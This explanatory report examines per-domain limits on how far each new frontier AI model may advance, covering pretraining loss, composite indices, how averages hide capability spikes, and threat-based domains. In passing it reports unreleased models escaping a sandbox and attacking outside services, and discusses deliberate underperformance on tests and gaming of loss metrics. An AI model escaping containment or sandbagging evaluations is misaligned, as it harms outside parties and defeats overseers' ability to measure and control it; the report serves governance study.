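# Dividing AI capabilities into domains for limits on how far each new model may advance

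## What a per-domain step limit is

A per-domain step limit is a rule that caps how much a developer's new AI model may improve on an earlier one in each of several areas of ability, such as finding software flaws or helping with laboratory biology. If the new model exceeds the cap in any one area, the developer must meet stated safety conditions before going further. The limit is meant to keep each advance small enough for people to examine before the next one arrives. The idea is part of a wider debate about how to "pace" frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day.

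### Scores, steps and thresholds

The simplest way to measure a model's ability is to give it a set of problems and record the share it solves. A time horizon instead expresses performance as the time a skilled person would need for the same tasks. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, estimates that time horizons in software engineering double roughly every seven months. A composite index combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one number. Developers also track pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unfamiliar text after its first stage of training.

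All of these numbers depend on how the model is tested as well as on the model itself. The same model solves more tasks with better prompts, software tools or a little extra training, and a model that refuses dangerous requests may fail a test it could otherwise pass. Anthropic (2023), the developer of the Claude models, warned of such false negatives in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk. Comparing two models therefore requires testing both with the same effort and tools, so that better testing is not mistaken for a more capable model.

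A step is the gain in measured capability from one model to the next in the comparison. A step limit forbids steps above a set size until the developer has met stated safety conditions. A capability threshold, by contrast, is a fixed level of ability at which stronger safeguards become compulsory, whatever the size of the step that reached it. A typical threshold, from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

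To illustrate the difference, suppose every domain has a score out of 100, a step limit of 15 points and a threshold at 70.

| Domain | Old model | New model | Step | Step limit | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding software flaws | 68 | 71 | 3 | within | reached |
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 30 | 52 | 22 | breached | not reached |
| AI research engineering | 55 | 60 | 5 | within | not reached |

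In software flaws, the new model has crossed the threshold, but its step was too small to trigger the step limit. In virology, it is still 18 points below the threshold, but it has covered more than half the distance in one step, and nobody can assume that the next model will also stay below it. A developer could sensibly use both a threshold and a step limit.

### The rule and what it leaves open

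A domain is a group of abilities or tasks that testers score together and that has its own limit. A partition is the full set of domains, along with the rules that assign each test to one of them. Write $S_d(M)$ for the score of model $M$ in domain $d$, and $L_d$ for the limit in that domain. The rule is then:

$$S_d(M_{\text{new}}) - S_d(M_{\text{old}}) \le L_d \quad \text{for every domain } d$$

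The limit applies to each domain separately, so a model that advances only slightly in nineteen domains still may not take a large step in the twentieth. The rule does not limit abilities outside all the domains.

The formula does not specify the domains, the scale of the scores, the comparison model, the size of each $L_d$, or what happens when a model exceeds a limit. The person dividing capabilities into domains may well find that everything except the domains has already been decided, but still has to know those decisions because they change what a domain's limit means.

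How much progress a step limit allows depends on the scale used to measure capability. A limit of 15 points allows both a rise from 40 to 55, which removes a quarter of a model's failures, and a rise from 84 to 99, which removes nearly all of them. With time horizons, growth from one hour to two and growth from ten hours to twenty are both one doubling, though the second adds ten times as many hours. On a logarithmic scale, a limit on the difference between two models' scores is a limit on how many times larger the new model's time horizon can be.

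The choice of comparison model can easily create a loophole. If each model is compared only with its immediate predecessor, a developer under a 15-point limit can take five 14-point steps and gain 70 points without ever meeting the safety conditions. The testing rule in Anthropic's 2024 policy avoided this problem by comparing each new model with the last one that had undergone a comprehensive assessment. Developers may also have an incentive to manipulate scores. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026, raises the possibility that companies would make their models deliberately underperform on tests, and suggests that auditors could catch this by training the models further on the relevant tasks. Under a step limit, developers would also be tempted to inflate the old model's score, since that shrinks the measured step just as lowering the new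 model's score does.

If a new model breaches the limit, the consequence could range from another round of tests to a halt in training. Intermediate options include delaying the model's release and banning its use to help build its successor.

### Why anyone wants small steps

The basic argument for a step limit is that people find many mistakes in an AI system only by testing or using it, and can correct them more easily before the system is strong enough to do great harm. If each model is only modestly more capable than one people already understand, they are likely to notice a new fault while there is still time to fix it.

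In July 2026, several unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of an internal sandbox (a closed test environment), took over a company computing cluster and attacked outside services, including the AI platform Hugging Face. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), noted that the economic damage was minimal but argued that a group of agents with similar faults and greater capabilities could have caused a catastrophe. On this view, the fault came to light while the models' capabilities were low enough for the damage to be survivable, and a much larger step might have skipped that level. The argument is counterfactual, so the incident illustrates it but doesn't prove it. It does explain why Amodei wants developers to slow capability gains until risk prevention can keep up. The AI Futures Project adds that evaluation after the event is no use where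 a single failure is irreversible.

A step limit does not, however, restrict how often a developer may take a step. The pace of progress depends on both the size and the frequency of the steps, so a developer that tests quickly could take many permitted steps in a year. Suppose the limit in software engineering were one doubling of the time horizon. On the trend of one doubling every seven months, a developer could release a new model every seven months and comply without any delay. If progress were twice as fast, the developer would need to complete a full round of tests every three and a half months to avoid delay.

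That may be too often. Anthropic's 2023 policy required new tests every three months, but the company later found that this schedule led its teams to favour frequent evaluations over thorough ones, and it extended the interval to six months. So $L_d$ can be too small as well as too large, because the limit defeats its purpose if steps are so small that nobody has time to test them properly.

### The objection from uneven growth

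A step limit assumes that a developer can choose the size of a step, but it may not be able to. A developer controls the computing power, the data and the length of training, but doesn't directly set the abilities that result. *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, assumes that new capabilities can emerge unintentionally and unpredictably as developers scale up their models. If so, a cautious increase in computing power could still produce a huge step in one domain. Anthropic conceded part of the point in 2023, saying that models come in discrete sizes, that testing them partway through training takes effort, and that performance during training may not rise in line with computing power.

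Some of the unevenness comes from the scoring. If a task has ten stages that must all go right, a model that gets each stage right 80% of the time finishes about 11% of such tasks, while one that gets each stage right 95% of the time finishes about 60%. A moderate improvement in the underlying skill produces a large jump in the score. A finer scale would smooth out the jump, but that isn't obviously better, because the jump is the real concern if the harm depends on someone finishing all ten stages.

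The objection is strong against any rule that caps an input, or a stand-in such as pretraining loss, because such a cap limits dangerous abilities only as far as they track what is capped. It is weaker against a rule that uses scores in the domains themselves. That rule cannot prevent a jump during training, but the tests can reveal the jump afterwards, and the rule can then delay release, internal use or more training. This is too late for harms that could occur before anyone has run the tests, which is a reason to test during training as well.

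### Early company policies and coordinated pausing

The oldest policy resembling a step limit is a trigger for retesting. In September 2023, Anthropic committed to testing for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", as well as every three months. Effective compute counts better methods as extra computing power, so a technique that gets the same result from a quarter of the computation raises it fourfold. Anthropic proposed tracking it with measures such as loss on a test set.

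The company's stated reason was to limit overshoot, meaning how far a model might pass a danger level before anyone noticed. It combined the fourfold interval with a sixfold buffer, designing its tests to give warning when a model was still a factor of six in effective compute below the danger level. If a model only just avoided setting off the warning, its effective compute could grow at most fourfold before the next test, leaving it below the danger level by a factor of 1.5. If the warning did go off and the required safeguards were not ready, Anthropic was to pause training. The scheme works only if danger rises reasonably steadily with effective compute, and the objection from uneven growth is that it may not.

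In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer, explaining that the science of evaluation could not yet support a precise figure. It kept the fourfold trigger, now for performance on automated tests in "risk-relevant domains", and added six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods as an alternative trigger. The company planned to track effective compute as a single number, based on a weighted combination of datasets, rather than separately for each domain. The trigger also did not cap the size of a jump. After a tenfold jump, Anthropic had to assess the model comprehensively, but could carry on if it was still far enough from every threshold. A footnote came closer to a step limit. When a model was barely below a threshold, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer could, at their discretion, hold further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until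 stronger safeguards were in place.

*Coordinated Pausing* proposes that developers evaluate their models for dangerous capabilities and pause certain research and development whenever a model fails. Other developers are notified and pause related work. They resume only after someone has analysed the capability, adequate precautions are in place and the work meets certain safety thresholds. The paper describes four versions, from least to most compulsory: voluntary pauses under public pressure, an agreement among developers, a shared auditor whose findings bind them all, and a legal duty. It identifies antitrust law as a particular obstacle, since competitors would be agreeing to hold back. The scheme enforces thresholds, because a failed evaluation triggers the pause, but the same procedures could enforce a step limit.

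### The calls to pace the frontier in 2026

Interest in the speed of AI progress, rather than its level, grew sharply in the second half of 2026. In July, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. IFP counted over 1,300 signatories in August and complained that "pacing" was vague enough to cover many policies. IFP's own version of pacing specifies risky activities in automated AI research, sets thresholds for them, and shifts resources elsewhere once a developer exceeds one.

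The AI Futures Project proposed several options. One reserves most of a company's computing power for outside customers and openly published safety research (for example, 70% and 25%). Another lets companies use a model for AI research only once some months, perhaps nine, have passed since it finished training. The most ambitious option caps the risk itself, as judged by independent assessors. The group suggested using a single metric, possibly focused on risky capabilities, to check whether the compute shares were working. It gave the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite index, as an example.

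In September Amodei called for outside evaluators inside the companies, for democracies to share common standards and limits on "the rate of unchecked AI progress", and for coordination with authoritarian governments where possible. On 30 November he followed with an outline for legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable but proposed, among other things, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human guidance. Anthropic also adopted a small speed limit of its own. It will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on more capable successors, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’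 on AI* (2026) reported that Amodei himself had recommended 60 to 90 days.

The waiting period partly resembles a step limit, because a sufficiently large advance triggers it. But Anthropic has not put a number on "advances the frontier" or listed any domains, and the rule imposes a delay rather than a cap on the size of the advance. The proposed law also has a separate pacing element. According to Parekh's (2026) summary in *AI*, it would use capability thresholds to block training or deployment of models without matching gains in safety and security.

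The same day, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improve, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each successive threshold. Altman and Brockman prefer to measure capability by perplexity, which is pretraining loss on another scale. The limits concern the distance from human ability, not from the previous model, so they amount to a movable threshold on one overall measure. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, observed that the post sets no first limit, names no one to check compliance and attaches no penalty. The education technologist Stephen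 Downes (2026), in a piece also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, more bluntly read the post as a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". He has a point for now, because developers cannot be held to a limit whose value has not been set.

### Whether anyone applies such a limit now

As of early December 2026, no developer or law appears to apply a true per-domain step limit. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, in the version that took effect in July, relies on capability thresholds and on risk reports every three to six months. Its one test of speed, for automated AI research, is whether AI has helped to double the rate of progress, so that two years of progress at the earlier rate would take one. If the normal yearly gain were a ninefold increase in effective compute, the doubled rate would be 81-fold. But the test concerns aggregate capabilities,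 and crossing it calls for stronger safeguards without capping the next model's gain.

For other developers and for legislation, the evidence is indirect. The November proposals from Anthropic and OpenAI both treat binding limits on progress as something companies and governments have yet to create, which suggests that no stricter, domain-by-domain version is already in force. The nearest equivalents are capability thresholds, composite indices and the pacing proposals, so most of the evidence on how to choose domains has to come from them.

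## Why one overall measure can hide a large jump

The simplest partition puts every test in a single domain. This avoids arguments about boundaries and gives each model one overall score, but that score can hide a large jump in one area. In the invented example above, the average gain across the three domains is 10 points, so the model would have stayed within an overall limit of 15 despite its 22-point jump in virology.

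An overall measure could still be better if it detected dangers that separate tests miss, or if abilities always rose together. OpenAI made the most serious argument for an overall measure in November 2026, and Anthropic replied within two weeks with its own figures.

### OpenAI's case for limiting loss

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that rival developers use pretraining loss to compare their models and set shared safety standards. He argued that developers' many techniques mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. If surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, then pretraining loss, which measures prediction, should give some warning of them.

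A model reads text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If $p_i$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, its loss over $N$ tokens is:

$$\ell = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

Perplexity is $e^{\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the loss, and lower values are better. A loss of 0.9 gives a perplexity of about 2.5, so on average the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens.

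OpenAI measures loss on code from its own codebase that it keeps out of training. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that this loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and that OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. He admits that he doesn't know what those abilities will be and that developers may not be testing for them yet, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026).

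He therefore suggested "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would not cross the first limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. These limits are thresholds, but a step limit could use the same measure by capping how far loss may fall from one model to the next.

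Loss has advantages for either purpose. A developer knows it before the later stages of training. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, criticised the proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Loss is also hard to saturate. A benchmark stops distinguishing between models once they all solve nearly everything in it. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that loss has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Unlike any list of domains, loss can also signal, by falling sharply, that a model has improved at something nobody has thought to test.

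*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four weaknesses that Pachocki concedes. Loss is difficult to compare across companies. It isn't tied to evaluations that anyone could act on, so a developer can't tell from a fall of 0.03 whether to worry about viruses or software. It leaves out advances made after pretraining. Finally, its floor is unknown. Loss can never reach zero, because some of any text is unpredictable even to a perfect reader, and nobody knows how close to the floor a large gain in ability might still occur.

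### What loss leaves out

Pretraining loss does not depend on later training, and this is its most important omission for a step limit. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many outputs and training reinforces the ones that score highly. This stage teaches a model to solve scientific problems, write code and act as an assistant.

To show the size of the gap, Kaplan set loss beside Anthropic's composite index for several OpenAI models. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the figures:

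| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's composite index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The index rose by 15.5 points between GPT-4o and o1, but under a step limit on loss, o1 would have counted as no advance at all. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower on the index, so a rule that forbade any loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model. On a smaller scale, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index.

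Kaplan chose these examples to make a point, so they don't show how much AI progress loss misses in general. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to estimate this using 19 reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He predicted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its release date and its loss before later training, adjusted for how the model splits text into tokens. Among models with the same loss, scores rose 6.9 points a year. The best open models overall gained 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of the pace remained with loss held constant (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%).

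If the same held for the leading companies, a perfectly enforced cap on loss would roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that the result carries over, especially to a world with a cap. Companies that could no longer improve their pretraining would presumably put more work into everything else, so progress might slow by less than half.

Caputo (2025) had already warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that planned laws in several jurisdictions assumed AI would become more capable through larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to methods that have a model reason for longer when it answers.

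### Gaming a limit, and working around it

A limit on loss gives a developer a reason to make its model look worse at prediction than it is. Larsen and colleagues, writing for the AI Futures Project, give the deliberately silly example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model assigns Z a probability of zero, and since $-\ln 0$ is infinite, one Z in the test text makes its loss infinite, though it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick at once, but there are probably subtler ones. It may also be unclear what counts as cheating, for example if a company has good technical reasons to train its models to predict several tokens at a time.

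Differences between companies also affect the measure, even when no one is trying to game it. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. This makes each token easier to predict, so Anthropic's models would appear closer to a fixed limit than they are. OpenAI employees replied that this was easy to adjust for, and Ivanov's calculation does adjust for it. Each company also measures loss using its own code as test data, so for now an outsider can compare the slopes of their curves but not the values. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset. That seems right, though someone would have to keep it out of everyone's training data.

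Kaplan's other objection would apply even if everyone measured honestly. If pretraining hits a limit, companies will scale up reinforcement learning instead, and "That may be a more dangerous path" (quoted in The Rupture Brief). Reinforcement learning rewards whatever scores well, including behaviour its designers didn't intend, so it has its own alignment problems. It is also less predictable than pretraining, and the limit would make it the main source of new abilities.

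Companies could also use the waiting time to find better training methods. Larsen and colleagues call the result an overhang, meaning improvements that a company has discovered but not yet used. If the standard loosens, or a company breaks it, the next model could use all of them at once, so a limit meant to keep steps small could lead to a very large one. Overhangs aren't unique to limits on loss, however. Larsen and colleagues say that nearly every proposal for slowing AI creates one, including the delays and compute shares they prefer.

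They still support the proposal, even as it stands. They think the time gained from a temporary slowdown is probably worth a faster catch-up later, that auditors would notice the worst gaming, and that leaving out reinforcement learning makes a limit on loss incomplete rather than harmful. They would like the proposal much more if it restricted unused algorithmic progress and had an outside party judge compliance. But they think existing pretrained models may be good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, in which case a cap on loss would come too late to prevent the step they fear most.

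Kaplan wants to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last two are close to being domains in the sense used here. Biology and hacking are not on the list, so a jump in either would have to show up in the measure of overall capability.

### When loss and the indices disagree

Progress also sped up greatly in OpenAI's data. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the losses of 13 OpenAI models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to these losses and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would have taken almost three years at the earlier rate, but takes less than five months at the later one.

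The exact multiple depends on how one draws the lines. METR puts it at roughly four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small.

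gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research in quick succession. On this account, progress in 2026 was a one-off catch-up, and METR should have treated that as the default hypothesis. Which explanation is right hardly matters for a step limit, because saved-up research and a lasting acceleration can both produce a large step.

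According to Techkoll, a METR research note from 5 December found no matching acceleration in two composite indices, the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's own. The note offers the hypothesis that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as long written reasoning, and that this ability can raise benchmark scores while loss stays the same.

Two years earlier, the two measures disagreed in the opposite direction. The best score on the Epoch index began to climb about 90% faster in April 2024, as Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* shows, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. OpenAI's loss barely moved in those years. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) observes that GPT-5.2 scored much the same on this measure as GPT-4, although nearly three years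 separate the two models. A regulator would have needed an index to notice the acceleration of 2024 and loss to notice whatever happened to pretraining in 2026.

### How an index combines benchmarks

An obvious response is to replace loss with a composite index, since an index scores the finished model and so includes the gains from reinforcement learning. This repairs the omission but leaves a different fault. Loss misses some gains because of when developers measure it. An index can include a gain and still dilute it until nobody notices. (Loss has this second fault too, because it is an average over tokens, and a model could become much better at predicting a rare kind of text without moving the total much.)

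The method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, who combined around 40 benchmarks and 200 models. They assume that each model $m$ has a single capability $C_m$, rather like a chess rating, and that each benchmark $j$ has a difficulty $D_j$ and a slope $a_j$. An S-shaped curve connects these to the score. A standard version is:

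$$\text{score}_{mj} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j (C_m - D_j)}}$$

A model whose capability is far below a benchmark's difficulty scores near zero, one that matches it scores about half, and one far above it scores close to 100%. The slope is how quickly scores rise between those extremes as capability increases. A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores. Because capabilities and difficulties are on one scale, the method can compare two models that have never taken the same benchmark.

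If a model does far better on one benchmark than its other results would predict, raising $C_m$ to match that result would worsen the predictions for all the other benchmarks. The fit therefore raises $C_m$ only a little and treats most of the difference as error. Near the middle of the curve, the result is close to a weighted average. If 39 equally weighted benchmarks imply a capability of 150 and the fortieth implies 190, the index comes out at about 151. Benchmarks that the model has nearly saturated have very little effect on the index, because the curve is almost flat there. If several new models jump on the same benchmark, the fit can account for part of the jump by giving that benchmark a steep slope.

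Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number oversimplifies, and they didn't design their method to detect a spike in one domain. In their simulations, it reliably detects a doubling in the overall speed of progress within two to three months, which is useful for pacing. It works well because scores on different tests tend to rise together, which they don't do during a spike.

An index can also hide a jump if it doesn't test the domain where the jump occurs. The unofficial notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describe the version Anthropic used to evaluate its Claude Mythos Preview model. This version mixes internal and public benchmarks and can estimate a model's score from any subset of them, so a jump in hacking ability will affect the comparison only if the new model has taken a hacking test. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists nine evaluations in the company's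 index, under knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. None of them is devoted to hacking, so a jump there would raise the index only if it also improved results in related areas such as coding.

Epoch AI also publishes separate scores for some areas, and they differ enough to change the order of the leading models. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. GPT-6 Astra scores 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scores 167. The 6-point difference between GPT-6 Astra's scores in the two areas is larger than the 4-point difference between its overall score and that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores measure each model's level, not its advance over an earlier model, so they don't prove that either area jumped, but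 they do show how much a model's scores in different areas can vary from its overall score.

### How much an average hides

The dilution is easy to calculate. Suppose a domain consists of $k$ equally weighted parts, all scored on the same scale. One part gains $J$ points, each of the others gains $b$, and the limit for the domain is $L$, with $b < L < J$. The domain's gain is the mean:

$$\frac{J + (k-1)b}{k} = b + \frac{J - b}{k}$$

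The model passes if this is no more than $L$. Subtracting $b$ from both sides and rearranging gives the number of parts at which the spike disappears from view:

$$k \ge \frac{J - b}{L - b}$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new model gains 2 points in each of 23 task families (sets of similar test tasks) and 26 points in a 24th, and that the limit on the average gain is 5 points. The average over all 24 families is 3 points, which is within the limit. Smaller domains can hide the jump too. The large gain is 24 points above the others and the limit is 3 points above them, so a domain containing the 24th family stays within the limit if it has at least $24/3 = 8$ families.

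| Families in each domain | Number of domains | Gain in the domain with the spike | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1 | 3 | passes |
| 12 | 2 | 4 | passes |
| 8 | 3 | exactly 5 | passes |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | breaches |
| 4 | 6 | 8 | breaches |
| 1 | 24 | 26 | breaches |

Every domain without the spike gains 2 points in each of these arrangements. The model is the same in all of them, and whether it may go ahead depends only on where the domain boundaries are drawn.

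Tightening the limit on the overall measure to just under 3 would stop the model in the example, but it would also stop a model that gained 3 points in each of the 24 families and had no spike. Both have the same mean, so no limit on the mean can stop one and allow the other. A limit that close to ordinary growth would also cause false alarms from noise in the tests.

Rearranging the formula gives the largest jump that can hide in a domain, $b + k(L-b)$, which may be more useful to somebody drawing up a partition. With the same limit and typical gain, that is 14 points in a domain of four families and 74 points in a domain of 24. An even larger jump can hide if the other families improve more slowly. If 23 of the 24 families didn't improve at all, the last one could go from 0 to 100 and the overall gain would be only about 4.2 points.

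Real indices seldom weight their parts equally, so the number of parts can mislead. If the part that jumps has a share $w$ of the total weight, the domain gains $b + w(J-b)$, and the jump stays hidden whenever $w$ is at most $(L-b)/(J-b)$. That threshold is one eighth in the example, so a 26-point jump on a hacking test with 5% of the weight would stay hidden, however few other tests there were.

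Adding a test to an average may reveal a gain that the old measure omitted, but it also reduces the weight of every other test, so a spike in any of them becomes harder to see. The effect of the phrase "and other measurements" in Pachocki's proposal therefore depends on how those measurements are used. If each has its own limit, the proposal already begins to divide capabilities into domains, but if they are all combined into one number, a broader set of tests could make the limit less sensitive to a spike.

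An overall limit can still catch a broad advance that separate limits would miss. A model that gained 4 points in each of the 24 families would stay within a limit of 5 in each domain, however the domains were drawn, but would exceed an overall limit of 3.5. Such an advance may deserve a closer look too, so there is a case for having both, with the overall limit set lower than the limits for each domain.

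### A jump in hacking ability

Large gains in a single dangerous area do happen. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 81% on a hacking test, against 33% for its predecessor. We can't call this a spike without knowing how much the model gained elsewhere, because a model that improved by 40 points at everything would have breached any sensible overall limit. But if hacking were one part of an equally weighted index and every other part gained 2 points, the average gain would stay below a 5-point limit in any index with 16 or more parts.

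Moonshot had already reduced the jump by removing material on cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse, which lowered the hacking score from 90.5% to 81%. This precaution would reduce the measured gain by 9.5 points under a limit on hacking alone, but by only about 0.4 points in an overall index of 24 equal parts. A developer trying to stay within an overall limit would therefore have little reason to take the precaution.

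## Dividing by threat

A separate limit on hacking would have given Moonshot a reason to take that precaution. Setting such a limit requires first deciding that hacking should be its own domain. Most AI developers choose domains by asking how AI could contribute to a disaster, then working back to the abilities that would matter most and testing for those. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published safety policies, which commonly set capability thresholds. The areas those thresholds cover are the closest thing to an existing division of AI capabilities into domains.

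### From a harm to a domain

A threat model describes a path from an AI ability to a serious harm, including who acts and what stops them today. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by an industry body, developers first pick broad areas of risk, then write detailed scenarios with the help of experts, and use the scenarios to design tests. In smaller steps, the procedure is:

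1. Describe a harm, including who causes it and how bad it is.
2. List everything the person or AI system must do to bring it about.
3. Find the step that stops them today, which the Forum calls a bottleneck.
4. Name the ability that would remove that obstacle.
5. Choose tests for the ability.
6. Group these tests with those from related threats to form a domain.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) similarly traces the main foreseeable paths to severe harm. It then defines each "critical capability level" as the minimal set of abilities a model would need in order to follow such a path.

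Suppose a small criminal group wants to shut down the computer systems of many hospitals at once. The group must choose its targets, find a flaw in software the hospitals share, use the flaw to get in, and spread through each network unnoticed. Choosing targets is easy, but finding an unknown flaw in well-defended software has usually taken rare expertise, so a small group would probably fail at that step. The tests would therefore measure how well a model can find and exploit unknown flaws without expert help. Testers could give it programs with unpublished flaws in a closed environment and count how many it finds and exploits. Attacks on power grids may depend on the same ability, so tests for that threat would go in the same domain.

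Rough numbers help to locate the bottleneck. Let $p_i$ be the chance of completing step $i$ after succeeding at all the earlier ones. If one failed step ruins the attempt, the chance that the whole attempt succeeds is:

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

No amount of help can raise $p_i$ above 1, so perfect help with a single step multiplies $P$ by at most $1/p_i$. With invented numbers for the hospital attack:

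| Step | Chance of success without AI | Most that perfect help could multiply $P$ by |
|---|---|---|
| Choose targets | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Find a usable flaw | 0.02 | 50 |
| Get in | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| Spread without attracting attention | 0.3 | 3.3 |

The whole attempt has about a 0.4% chance of success, and finding a flaw is the bottleneck. If a model raises the chance of finding one to 0.5, the attempt succeeds about 11% of the time. Spreading is then the bottleneck, because perfect help with it could still multiply $P$ by 3.3, while perfect help with finding flaws could only double it. If the next model is no better at finding flaws but raises the chance of spreading to 0.9, the overall chance goes from 11% to 32%. That is a bigger rise in percentage points than the first model caused, but the measured step would be zero in a domain that only tested for finding flaws.

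Anyone using this procedure for a step limit should therefore look for the bottleneck again after each model, and assume the attacker already has that model's help. A threshold needs a fixed baseline instead. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) compares what a model makes possible with what people could do using the tools of 2021. If that baseline moved forward with every release, each model might look only slightly more dangerous than the last.

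The Forum also describes threat simulations, which don't depend on having identified the right bottleneck. People attempt a safe version of a large part of the scenario, some with the model and some without, and testers measure how much the model raises their success rate. These simulations are slower and need human participants. Developers can also compare a new model with an older one on benchmarks. Of the Forum's methods, this comes closest to measuring a step, but the Forum warns that general benchmarks can miss a narrow gain.

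### What the current lists have in common

OpenAI calls the areas it measures most closely Tracked Categories. Its separate list of Research Categories covers areas where it doesn't think the threat models or tests are ready, or where the ability would mainly weaken other safeguards. Google DeepMind has critical levels in each of its domains and lower "tracked" levels in some. Anthropic's 2026 policy updates discuss thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for AI research, but none for hacking.

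The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has a safety chapter for developers of the most capable models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarizes how the company follows that chapter, and also covers its duties under a Californian law. The last column below gives the areas that the framework lists.

| Area | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Google DeepMind | Anthropic, 2026 updates | EU Code, as OpenAI summarises it |
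|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | tracked | yes | yes | yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | research only | yes | none discussed | yes |
| Hacking | tracked | yes | none discussed | yes |
| AI research | tracked | yes | yes | within loss of control |
| Loss of control | research only | yes, alongside AI research | sabotage risk reports | yes |
| Manipulation | no | yes, exploratory | none discussed | yes, exploratory |

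Every column includes chemical and biological weapons and AI research, though the last one doesn't list AI research separately. Hacking appears in three columns. The lists differ most on manipulation and on how to treat a model that acts against its developer.

The agreement among the four columns is weaker evidence of where the danger lies than four independent judgements would be, because the lists have influenced one another. OpenAI says Meta's framework informed its criteria for choosing categories, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that company frameworks have served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the EU.

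### What gets an area onto the list

OpenAI publishes the clearest rules for admission. An area becomes a Tracked Category if its risk passes five tests:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable path from frontier AI to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
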